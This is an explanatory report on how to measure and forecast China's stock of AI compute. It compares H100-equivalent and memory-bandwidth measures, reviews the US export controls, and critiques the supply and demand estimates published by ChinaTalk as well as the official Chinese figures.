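# Forecasting how quickly a country's AI compute stock can grow

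## What is a country's AI compute stock, and how is it measured?

A country's AI compute stock is the total processing power of the AI chips it holds at a given date. These chips perform the arithmetic behind AI models, and companies use thousands of them in data centres to train new models and run existing ones for users. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, ranks them as the most important physical input to AI systems. The size of the stock limits how large a model a country's companies can train and how many users they can serve, and its growth rate limits how quickly both can increase.

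Most work on estimating and forecasting such stocks concerns China. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, but smugglers have brought in some of the restricted chips, and the Chinese government has spent years and a great deal of money developing a domestic supply. Nobody publishes a reliable count of the chips China gets from these sources, so analysts make rough estimates from company accounts, customs records, indictments and reports on factory capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip tally from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

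### From wafer to data centre

Forecasters count a package of several pieces of silicon as one AI chip. The logic die does the computing. Stacks of ordinary memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside it, store a model's numbers and feed them to the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, a base with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², according to Epoch AI's September 2026 report on Huawei, so designers who want more computing power in one package put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Memory accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026).

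Five companies come up in nearly every forecast for China:

- Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most AI developers prefer, Chinese ones included.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry that makes Nvidia's logic dies (a foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs).
- Huawei designs the Ascend series, the leading Chinese AI chips.
- SMIC is China's leading foundry and Huawei's main partner. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese fabrication of logic dies three to five years behind TSMC.
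- CXMT is China's largest memory maker, three to four years behind the world's leaders by the same account, and has only recently begun to make HBM in quantity.

Production begins when a fab starts work on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which it prints many copies of a die. The manufacturer cuts up the wafer and throws away the dies that fail. The share that works is the yield, and it drops steeply as dies get larger. Meanwhile, a memory maker produces and stacks the memory dies, and a packaging plant then mounts the logic and memory dies together. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend chip, so capacity that opens in the autumn adds nothing to that year's stock. Every chip needs all of its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many chips can be finished. A count of finished chips doesn't show which part was scarcest, so Epoch AI's *AI chip components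 documentation* tracks memory, packaging and logic dies separately.

A finished chip can't do any work until it has a server, host processors, networking, cooling, power and a building. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Ascend 910B and 910C chips at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s on paper, and that the site has 170 MW of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

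### Stock and flow

A stock is an amount at a date, and a flow is what enters or leaves over a period. For AI compute the two fit together in one line:

*stock next year = stock this year − losses + legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic output*

All the terms have to be in the same unit of processing power. Suppose a country starts the year with the equivalent of 2 million H100s, loses 5% of them, and adds 900,000 through imports, smuggling and production. It ends the year with 2.8 million, 40% more than it started with. To grow by 40% again the following year, with the same rate of loss, it has to add 1.26 million. If it adds the same number every year, its growth rate falls, so a forecast of steady percentage growth assumes that the total from the three sources will rise every year.

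The identity is true by definition, but forecasters still have to decide what to count in each term. "Domestic output" is the least clear-cut. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, two Korean companies. Forecasters count such chips as Chinese output because the finished product came from a Chinese company, but the number of these chips is a poor measure of what Chinese fabs can make without foreign parts. An analyst who added both the imported dies and Huawei's finished chips to the compute stock would count the same silicon twice.

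Most published estimates set losses to zero. ChinaTalk does not deduct chips that have burnt out, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments by the main chip designers, does not subtract retired chips, on the grounds that recent shipments are much larger than old ones. Worldwide sales growth supports this reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate had always held, chips more than two years old would make up 16% of all the computing power ever sold (1 ÷ 2.5²), and chips more than four years old under 3%. China's purchases have depended more on the rules in force at the time than on a steady trend, but the effect of ignoring losses is still modest. By ChinaTalk's estimate, foreign chips that China bought legally before the end of 2023 make up about 12% of the total inside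 the country. The omission matters more in a forecast that runs to 2030, when a chip bought in 2024 will be six years old.

The size of the stock also depends on when a chip is counted. Epoch tries to count chips on delivery, when they are ready to install, but some then sit uninstalled for months until a data centre is ready. The count of delivered chips is therefore always somewhat larger than the number in use.

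### Owned, located or rented

"China's compute" can mean the chips located in China, the chips Chinese companies own anywhere in the world, or the chips Chinese companies can use. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, those chips count only as usable. If it builds and owns a data centre there, the chips count as owned and usable, but not as located in China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* likewise estimates the compute an individual developer uses separately from the compute it owns.

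Legality also depends on where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips were smuggled into China in breach of US controls, but renting the same chip models in a data centre abroad is generally legal. The stock-and-flow identity above therefore applies only to chips in the country. Compute rented abroad should be counted separately, because it can change when a contract starts or ends, without any chip crossing a border.

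Counting chips that a country's companies rent remotely can change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's total for China of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes roughly a million that Chinese companies use remotely. China's share of the world total, which ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI as 20 million, is 14% with the rented chips and 9% without them. Epoch AI estimates a share of about 10% since 2022 from customs records and domestic production, a method that counts chips only by location. The 14% and 10% estimates could therefore differ only in which chips they count as China's, not in how many chips there are.

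### The US export controls

The foreign part of China's stock is a record of what American rules allowed at each date. Four changes shape it.

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted chips by arithmetic speed and by the speed of their links to other chips, which ended sales of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100.
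- October 2023: the department closed that route and set a much stricter limit on arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under it and, by Epoch AI's dating, sold it in China from February 2024.
- December 2024: the controls reached HBM itself, which Chinese companies had been stockpiling in the preceding months.
- April 2025: the department required a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it would get licences after all, and in January 2026, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China’s Good Enough AI Stack*, the department opened the stronger H200 to case-by-case licensing.

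Each change in the controls altered the kind of chip that China bought as well as the number. ChinaTalk counts about 116,000 H800s from the first year of controls and about 1.5 million H20s from the period after October 2023. The number of chips rose about thirteenfold, but their combined arithmetic speed slightly less than doubled.

### The H100-equivalent and its rivals

To add an H800 to an H20 and an Ascend, analysts need a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e). The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI defines the unit as a ratio of peak speeds:

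*H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's 1,979 trillion)*

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. "8-bit" refers to the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch chose 8 bits because AI companies now use that format widely, for both training and inference (running finished models). The speeds are "dense", meaning they apply to ordinary matrices. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second, which is twice the dense speed and holds only for matrices with zeros in a prescribed pattern. Mixing dense speeds with these higher ones can therefore throw an estimate off by a factor of two.

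Measuring at 8 bits rather than 16 usually doesn't change a chip's speed relative to the H100, because a chip's speed roughly doubles when the number of bits is halved. The H100 itself performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8.

The Ascend 910C is an exception to this pattern because it has no native support for FP8, the usual 8-bit format. Epoch AI instead divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed and gets roughly three quarters of an H100. This convention is reasonable but generous, since a developer whose model runs in FP8 on H100s but must use 16 bits on the 910C gets only about 0.38 of an H100 from each chip. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, counts 650,000 910Cs as about 499,000 H100e; at 0.38 each, they would be worth about 250,000. Estimates for the older 910B also differ. ChinaTalk's figures imply 0.34 of an H100 per chip, while the 16-bit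 speeds in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) give 0.38. ChinaTalk names these conversion factors as a main source of uncertainty in its count of Chinese-made chips.

Some analysts prefer to measure against a newer chip, Nvidia's B300. If the number format stays the same, switching to B300-equivalents only rescales the total. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so every H100e count shrinks by that factor. The ratio changes if the B300 is measured at 4 bits, a format that Nvidia's newer chips support and the H100 does not. The B300's 4-bit speed is 6.8 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so an H100 counts as 0.15 of a B300 instead of the 0.4 it counts as at 16 bits, and a country with older chips appears to have less compute.

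US regulators use Total Processing Performance, also called Total Processing Power (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of each operation. With operations counted in trillions per second, the H100 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400. Multiplying by bit length cancels the effect of the number format, so for most chips TPP gives the same ranking as H100e. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives a control threshold of 4,800, about a third of the H100's score, whereas the Institute for Progress puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which implies a threshold near 1,600. The rules contain more than one threshold, so these multiples are hard to interpret without knowing which one is meant.

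Governments often quote AI compute in plain operations per second. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk tally cited a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals 1.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, or 0.8 million if they are 8-bit.

### What 1.5 million H20s are worth

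All the units above measure arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch numbers from its memory, and the rate at which it can do this, called memory bandwidth, sometimes holds it well below its peak arithmetic speed. The table compares five chips on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The H100's figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, the H20's from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the rest from Blablová and Rahman. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

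| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The H20 is unusual because Nvidia reduced its arithmetic speed to satisfy the export rules but left it with fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s. These are equivalent to about 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, but to about 1.79 million, eight times as many, by memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s per H20 and 3.35 TB/s per H100).

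Which figure is more accurate depends on the workload. A job that performs many operations on each byte it fetches is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, while a job that performs few is limited by its memory bandwidth. Based on their 8-bit speeds and bandwidths, the two chips are equally fast at about 88 operations per byte. Below that, the H20 is faster by up to 19%. Above it, the H100 is faster, and its lead reaches the full 6.7 times at about 590 operations per byte. Training and the first stage of answering a query, in which the model reads the prompt, tend to be limited by arithmetic speed. The stage in which the model writes its answer piece by piece tends to be limited by memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's stored values repeatedly. When the H20 and its two sister chips appeared, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that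 one of the three ran language models over 20% faster than the H100.

So 224,000 is a fair figure for what the H20s add to China's capacity to train models, but much too low for what they add to its capacity to serve users. The choice of unit also affects forecasts, and over a few years it can matter as much as any assumption about factories. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, it would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 measured by arithmetic speed, and 3.2% as much measured by memory bandwidth. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e nonetheless remains the standard for national totals, mainly because peak speeds are available for nearly every chip.

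### Paper speed and realised speed

Every figure in the table comes from a specification sheet, and no chip sustains its peak performance. Blablová and Rahman report that in trials by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, the H100 reached 70 to 75% of its 16-bit peak on large matrix multiplications. If all chips fell short by the same fraction, the ratios would not change, but the shortfall is probably larger for Ascend chips.

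The most quoted measurement comes from researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, who found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. The ratio of the chips' peak specifications is 76%. If 60% is right, 650,000 910Cs are equivalent to 390,000 H100s in use, and the usual count of 499,000 is over a quarter too high. Blablová and Rahman instead take 60% of the H100's peak, which gives the 910C about 593 trillion operations per second, or about 80% of its own peak. That would mean the 910C uses more of its capacity than the H100 does, which is hard to reconcile with everything else developers report about it. It seems more natural to read DeepSeek's result as a comparison of the speeds the two chips reached in use, in which case the 910C ran at 420 to 450 trillion, under 60% of its peak. Under either reading, this is one developer's result for one chip, which is weak evidence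 for discounting a national stock.

Software accounts for much of the shortfall. Programs for Nvidia chips run on CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia and its users have refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is over a decade younger, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Software can matter much more than hardware. Epoch AI cites measurements on the same model of Nvidia rack in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second with one program for managing users' requests and 9,228 with another. Software can also determine whether a training run succeeds. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the run did not finish even with help from Huawei's engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips has worked at a smaller scale. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly trained a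 language model entirely on domestic hardware by January 2024, and Huawei has trained its own models on several thousand Ascends. Many Chinese teams now use Ascends for inference and save their scarcer Nvidia chips for training.

Chinese developers who have to use Ascends will find and fix CANN's faults, and Epoch thinks CANN has a viable path to becoming competitive. If it does become competitive, China's usable compute would grow without any new chips, and the stock-and-flow identity would not capture that growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, but cautions that this is based on rated speed, which may not match speed in practice.

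### Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the weakness of Chinese chips matters much less than this implies. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He asked why China couldn't put together four or ten times as many chips, since its energy, he said, is free. Huang has an interest in the answer because he has lobbied for permission to sell to China, but his argument is still worth considering. If he is right, total H100e is nearly all one needs to know about a country's stock.

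The best evidence for his view is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that each Ascend has a third of a Blackwell's performance, but that the whole system, with five times as many chips, delivers 300 petaflops at 16 bits, nearly double the Nvidia rack. Every chip can exchange data with any other at the full speed of its links, which is less than half the speed of Nvidia's.

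ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds by comparing two imaginary countries that hold 2 million H100e each, one in 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other in about 7 million mostly weak ones. It argues that only the first can train the next generation of models, because the weak chips lack the newest number formats, have slow memory, and must send far more data across the network, which is always slower than a chip's own memory. The network argument is the strongest. The memory argument fits the example poorly because most of the second country's chips resemble the H20, which has faster memory than an H100 and eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. The example also spreads the second country's best chips across several clusters, but that handicap comes from how the country organises its chips, since weak chips can also be housed together.

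Huawei plans to ship a system this year that connects up to 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, a system that large can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Traffic between distant chips has to share links, so performance will depend on whether software can keep the heavy communication local. Some work suits this design, such as models made of many specialised sub-networks, which exchange huge numbers of tiny messages that need little bandwidth. Huawei has not published the system-wide data-flow figures that outsiders would need to judge how well it handles other work.

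Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kW per H100e. An actual H100 needs about 1.4 kW, including cooling and other overhead, because the chip draws up to 700 W and, by Epoch's rule of thumb, a data centre needs about twice the power of its chips.

Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at 4-bit precision, and Epoch's median estimates for 2026 are that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips and Huawei 1.5 million. If all of Nvidia's chips were B300s, Huawei would need to make about 40 million Ascend 950s to match them. It would actually need more, because some of Nvidia's chips belong to a faster generation. But Nvidia supplies the whole world, and one developer needs only a small part of that total to train a frontier model. Huang's claim is therefore more plausible if it means only that one Chinese developer could get enough chips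 to do this. That developer would need a much larger share of China's chips than any American lab holds of America's, and ChinaTalk doubts that its fierce domestic competitors would let it gather that many.

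## How much compute does the country already have?

Around the end of 2025, China had roughly 1.8 million H100e inside its borders, and Chinese companies used perhaps another million abroad. Both figures come from Aqib Zakaria's supply count for the newsletter ChinaTalk, which added up the chips China could have bought, smuggled or made. Nick Corvino's estimate, which ChinaTalk published the next day, worked backwards from the AI services that Chinese companies run. Zakaria and Corvino did not compare results until they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Any forecast of growth has to start from a number like this one, so the apparent agreement is worth checking.

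### Counting the chips

| Where the compute comes from | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| *Inside China* | *1,819,000* | |
| Used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

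The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China. H20s and H800s make up almost three quarters of the legally imported compute. About 198,000 A100s imported before the controls add 62,000 H100e, A800s add 38,000, and AMD's chips add 22,000. Zakaria left out Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which were still awaiting regulatory approval. His list also omits the H20's two sister chips and all chips older than the A100, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

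Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e on the domestic line. Nine other Chinese designers have sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but these total only 204,000 H100e, or an average of 0.17 H100e each. Alibaba's chip company T-Head, the largest of the nine, has sold 470,000 chips totaling 70,500 H100e. News reports about Chinese chip sales usually give the number of chips, which makes these companies look much more important than they are. The counts for at least three of the nine stop in mid-2025, so the domestic line is slightly too low.

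The other two lines come from simulations based on indictments, press reports and tender documents, and they have by far the widest intervals. The smuggling estimate seems too high at one step. Zakaria starts from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, and treats each as one H100. Epoch AI reports that the think tank took about a third of those chips to be older A100s, which lowers the total to 103,000 H100e. The correction removes 37,000 H100e, which is small next to an interval more than a million wide.

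The published range for the total matches the sums of the table's four lower limits (1.75 million) and four upper limits (4.8 million). That is a 90% interval only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel. A rough calculation (squaring the distance from each estimate to its limit, adding the squares and taking the square root) then gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million for the total and 1.4 to 2.7 million for the compute inside China. The right intervals are probably between these and the ones from simple addition, since some errors are shared. For example, a mistake about Chinese companies' demand for chips would affect the estimates of both smuggling and rental.

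Epoch AI gives a partial check on the in-country figure. Its median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, which is higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch puts that at roughly a third of China's total, excluding cloud compute abroad, which implies a total of about 2 million. But Zakaria took his Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch's data, so the two counts differ mainly on smuggling and would share any error in the rest. Epoch's dataset of chip owners gives a lower number for China because Epoch builds it from legal Nvidia sales and Huawei's whole output, without modelling smuggled chips. Those two items total 1.14 million H100e on ChinaTalk's numbers.

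### Counting from demand

Corvino's estimate for ChinaTalk starts with inference. He estimates each kind of AI service separately and finds that together they need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He estimates that 300 million casual users asking a chatbot a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100e. The largest use, at 50,000, is by companies that call AI models from their own software. Chinese developers disclose little about this use, so he scales it from American data. OpenAI has said that about 200 organisations use more than a trillion tokens a year each and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. If an H100e produces 0.8 million tokens an hour, it would take 41,000 H100e to supply those minimum amounts. Corvino adds a guess for the other American providers and assumes China needs 40% of the total. Recommendation algorithms need another 30,000, and surveillance, military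 and industrial systems need 45,000, the figure he trusts least.

Training needs a different method because a cluster runs at high load for weeks and then stops or switches to other work, so Corvino counts chip-hours. DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800-hours. He raises this by half because he thinks Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute, and then estimates how many runs of various sizes the country's companies and state bodies carry out. His total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 runs of the size he assumes for V3. If training clusters are active for four months a year at 80% load, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, and the country needs 128,000 H100e for training.

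He then corrects for idle time twice. Chips that serve users sit idle at night, and operators keep some capacity free for busy periods, so he assumes that 55% of these chips are working at any moment. Dividing the 237,000 running chips by 55% gives 431,000 deployed, and adding the training chips brings the installed base to 558,000. He then divides that by 20%, his estimate of the share of the whole fleet in use, and gets 2.8 million.

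Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips China has ever purchased that are in use at a given moment. It should therefore be divided into the number of chips in use, which is about 271,000, rather than into 558,000. That total is the 237,000 chips running inference plus an average of about 34,000 running training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). The table shows the results for both numbers.

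| Step | As published (H100e) | Following the definition of the 20% (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 431,000 deployed | 237,000 running |
| Training | 128,000 dedicated | 34,000 running on average |
| Sum | 558,000 | 271,000 |
| Divided by 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |

The published method thus corrects for idle time twice, first to get from running chips to deployed ones and then with a rate that already includes the same idle time. If China had 2.8 million H100e and only 271,000 were running, 9.7% would be in use, just below Corvino's own range of 10 to 30%.

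The calculation could hold if the 20% meant the share of purchased chips that are in service at all, but so low a share is hard to believe for the whole country. It would mean that four out of every five chips China has acquired are outside any working cluster, while its companies pay smugglers for more and use a million H100e abroad. Some of Corvino's reasons for the low figure do fit this reading, such as chips in transit and clusters that are still starting up, and idleness on that scale may exist in particular places.

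With the range of 10 to 30%, the corrected estimate is 0.9 to 2.7 million H100e, compared with the published 1.9 to 5.6 million. Either range is wide enough to agree with nearly any supply count, and Corvino himself calls the sensitivity to this one assumption dire. He also uses the published method to project the fleet that demand would imply at the end of 2026, with scenarios from 5 to 22 million H100e. The correction would cut each of them by about half.

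### Do the two counts cover the same chips?

Zakaria's 2.8 million includes the million H100e abroad. Corvino's coverage is less clear. He counts the work that China's AI companies do, wherever the chips are, so a Chinese chatbot running on rented chips in Malaysia counts toward his 237,000. But his last step divides by a 20% utilization rate for chips that China has purchased, and he calls the result the total Chinese chip stock. Rented chips aren't part of that stock, and they are probably in use more than 20% of the time, because customers pay for them by the hour and can stop renting them.

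If his result covers everything Chinese companies can use, the corrected 1.4 million is half of Zakaria's 2.8 million. If it covers only chips in China, 1.4 million is about three quarters of Zakaria's 1.8 million, but it is too high to the extent that some of the work takes place abroad. Given its range, the demand estimate is compatible with Zakaria's count under either reading, but it no longer supports 2.8 million in particular.

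A reader of ChinaTalk raised the opposite objection. According to the Fujian provincial government (2026), the head of China's National Data Administration put the country's daily token use at 140 trillion in March 2026. The reader calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e, which is correct at Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. But Corvino's figures for casual users imply a very different rate. If 1,000 H100e can serve 300 million people with 1,000 tokens a day each, one H100e handles 12.5 million tokens an hour, and 140 trillion tokens a day need only 470,000 H100e. Neither rate is absurd, because small models on well-tuned software need many times less compute than large ones. If the official total includes input as well as output tokens, the number of chips needed is lower still, because input tokens take much less chip time each. The same official said that daily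 use was just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion at the end. China's chip stock did not grow a hundredfold in that year, so token use is a poor guide to the number of chips.

### The official total

The Chinese government publishes its own figure for AI compute, which it calls intelligent computing power. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, a story for the state news agency Xinhua on the National Data Administration's annual report, gives the total as 1.59 million petaflops at FP16, the usual 16-bit format, or 1.61 million H100e. The report's figure matches the one for the end of 2025 in the reader's comment on Zakaria's count, and its precision rules out the lower reading of 0.8 million H100e, which assumed 8-bit operations.

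The official figure of 1.61 million H100e is close to ChinaTalk's 1.82 million for chips inside China, even though it is based on what is installed in data centres rather than what suppliers sold. An industry estimate is lower. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026 (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). The growth rate in the title implies 1,371 exaflops for 2025, or about 1.4 million H100e if IDC also counts at 16 bits.

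The label "FP16" doesn't show whether data-centre operators reported dense speeds or Nvidia's advertised speeds, which are twice as high. If they reported the advertised speeds, the official total is too high, by up to half for those chips. According to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), the United States publishes no national figure to compare with China's, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways.

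The history of the official series is a better reason for caution. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) quotes the industry ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 exaflops, or about 91,000 H100e. China had legally bought more than twice that from Nvidia by the end of 2023, by ChinaTalk's count. The ministry's 2024 figure must have left out most of the country's chips or measured them on another basis. The ministry's total was 788 exaflops by June 2025, according to People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. Six months later it had doubled to 1,590 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).

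That last rise equals 811,000 H100e in half a year, which new chips could hardly have supplied. American rules had stopped H20 sales in April, and half of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 is 156,000 H100e. Chinese-made chips would have had to account for the other 655,000, over 70% of all that Chinese designers are thought to have sold since the start of 2024. Some of the increase may be chips that companies had bought earlier and only then switched on, and some is probably existing data centres that had not been counted.

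Officials can also observe only part of the compute they report. In another Xinhua story, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, Gao (2025) says that the national monitoring system covered 857,000 petaflops at the end of December 2025, or 54% of the total announced for that date. By the end of March 2026, the system covered 1.37 million petaflops out of 1.88 million (CGTN, 2026). The monitored part grew by about 513,000 petaflops in those three months while the total grew by only about 290,000, so at least 220,000 petaflops of the newly monitored compute must already have been counted in the total based on someone's report.

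The official figures have kept rising since then, and different state bodies no longer agree. The industry ministry gave 2,185 exaflops for the end of June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). For the same date, the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million petaflops (Internet Info Agency, 2026), which is 10% more, a difference of 217,000 H100e. The most recent figure, in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), is 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, or 2.6 million H100e. It already exceeds what IDC and Inspur expect for the whole of 2026, another sign that their figures and the official ones don't count the same things.

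The central estimates of compute inside China at the end of 2025 are 1.4 million H100e from IDC and Inspur, 1.6 million from the government, 1.8 million from ChinaTalk and 2 million from Epoch AI. These estimates rest on perhaps two independent sources of evidence, sales data and facility reports. A forecaster who starts from 1.8 million is unlikely to be wrong by as much as a factor of two. The government's series is much less useful for measuring growth than for estimating the stock, because nobody outside the government can separate new chips from newly counted ones.

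### Chips that are not running

A count of sales includes chips still in warehouses, and their number depends on how long chips take to enter service after delivery. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China gained about 760,000 H100e a year from smuggling and domestic designers, if domestic sales were spread evenly over 2024 and 2025. A three-month delay would leave about 190,000 H100e waiting at the end of 2025, a tenth of the stock, and a six-month delay would double that. Both figures are a little low because sales were growing, which makes the newest chips a larger share of the total. The three-month figure is close to the gap of 211,000 between ChinaTalk's in-country count and the official one, but both are far too uncertain for the match to prove anything.

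Installed chips may also sit idle. CAICT, a state research institute, wrote in its 2025 report *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* that load varies widely across AI computing centres, and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned investors. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that data centres in the government's programme to move computing to the west of the country stand idle and that selling their capacity takes effort. The ministry puts rack utilisation in the country's computing facilities at 71.4%. That figure doesn't directly measure how busy AI chips are, because it covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, and a rack can be in use while its chips are idle.

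If Corvino's estimate of running compute is right, about 271,000 H100e were in use at an average moment. That equals 15% of ChinaTalk's in-country stock, though some of the work ran on rented chips. China's AI output could therefore grow a good deal without new chips if operators kept the existing ones busier. Even so, China may not have chips to spare. A company that trains a model for four months needs all its chips during those months, and idle chips in a provincial computing centre may be too few or too slow for the developers who are short of them.

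### Failure and retirement

Chips also break, and neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts the broken ones. If each type of chip arrived evenly over the period when China could get it, the average H100e in the country was about 15 months old at the end of 2025. Assuming that 5% of chips fail permanently each year, the estimate of 1.82 million H100e is too high by about 110,000, or 6%. At 10% a year, it is too high by about 220,000, or 12%, which is still smaller than the uncertainty about smuggling.

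Losses are probably heaviest among smuggled chips. Zakaria points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster of them and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair Nvidia hardware. But a company can take working chips out of a broken server and use them elsewhere, so a failure doesn't always remove as much compute as it first appears to.

How long operators choose to keep their chips matters far more to a forecast than to today's count. If they scrap every chip after five years, all of the 1.82 million H100e that China held at the end of 2025 would be gone by the end of 2030. If they keep chips for seven years, only those acquired before the end of 2023, about 218,000 H100e, would be gone, and 1.6 million would still be running, apart from failures. American companies may scrap old chips early because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Chinese companies have less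 reason to do so as long as they can't buy as many new chips as they want, so the longer life seems the better assumption for China. That would change if the US government allowed large sales of newer chips, or if Chinese fabs began to make enough of their own.

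## How many foreign chips can it import legally?

Company filings make past legal imports the best-documented part of China's supply, but future imports are much harder to predict. In the six months to May 2026, the US government approved more compute for sale to China than China had legally bought in all previous years, but only a small part seems to have reached the mainland.

### From revenue to chips

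Companies report revenue rather than the number of chips sold, so analysts divide the revenue from a product or region by an average price. The H20 is the easiest case because Nvidia designed it for China and had little reason to sell it elsewhere. Nvidia's H20 sales came to almost $18 billion, and ChinaTalk's count of 1.5 million chips implies an average price of about $12,000. If the true average was $10,000, China received 1.8 million H20s, or 269,000 H100e. At $14,000, it received 1.3 million, or 192,000 H100e. These estimates differ by about 4% of the compute in the country, so even a poor guess at the price has little effect on the estimate of China's total compute.

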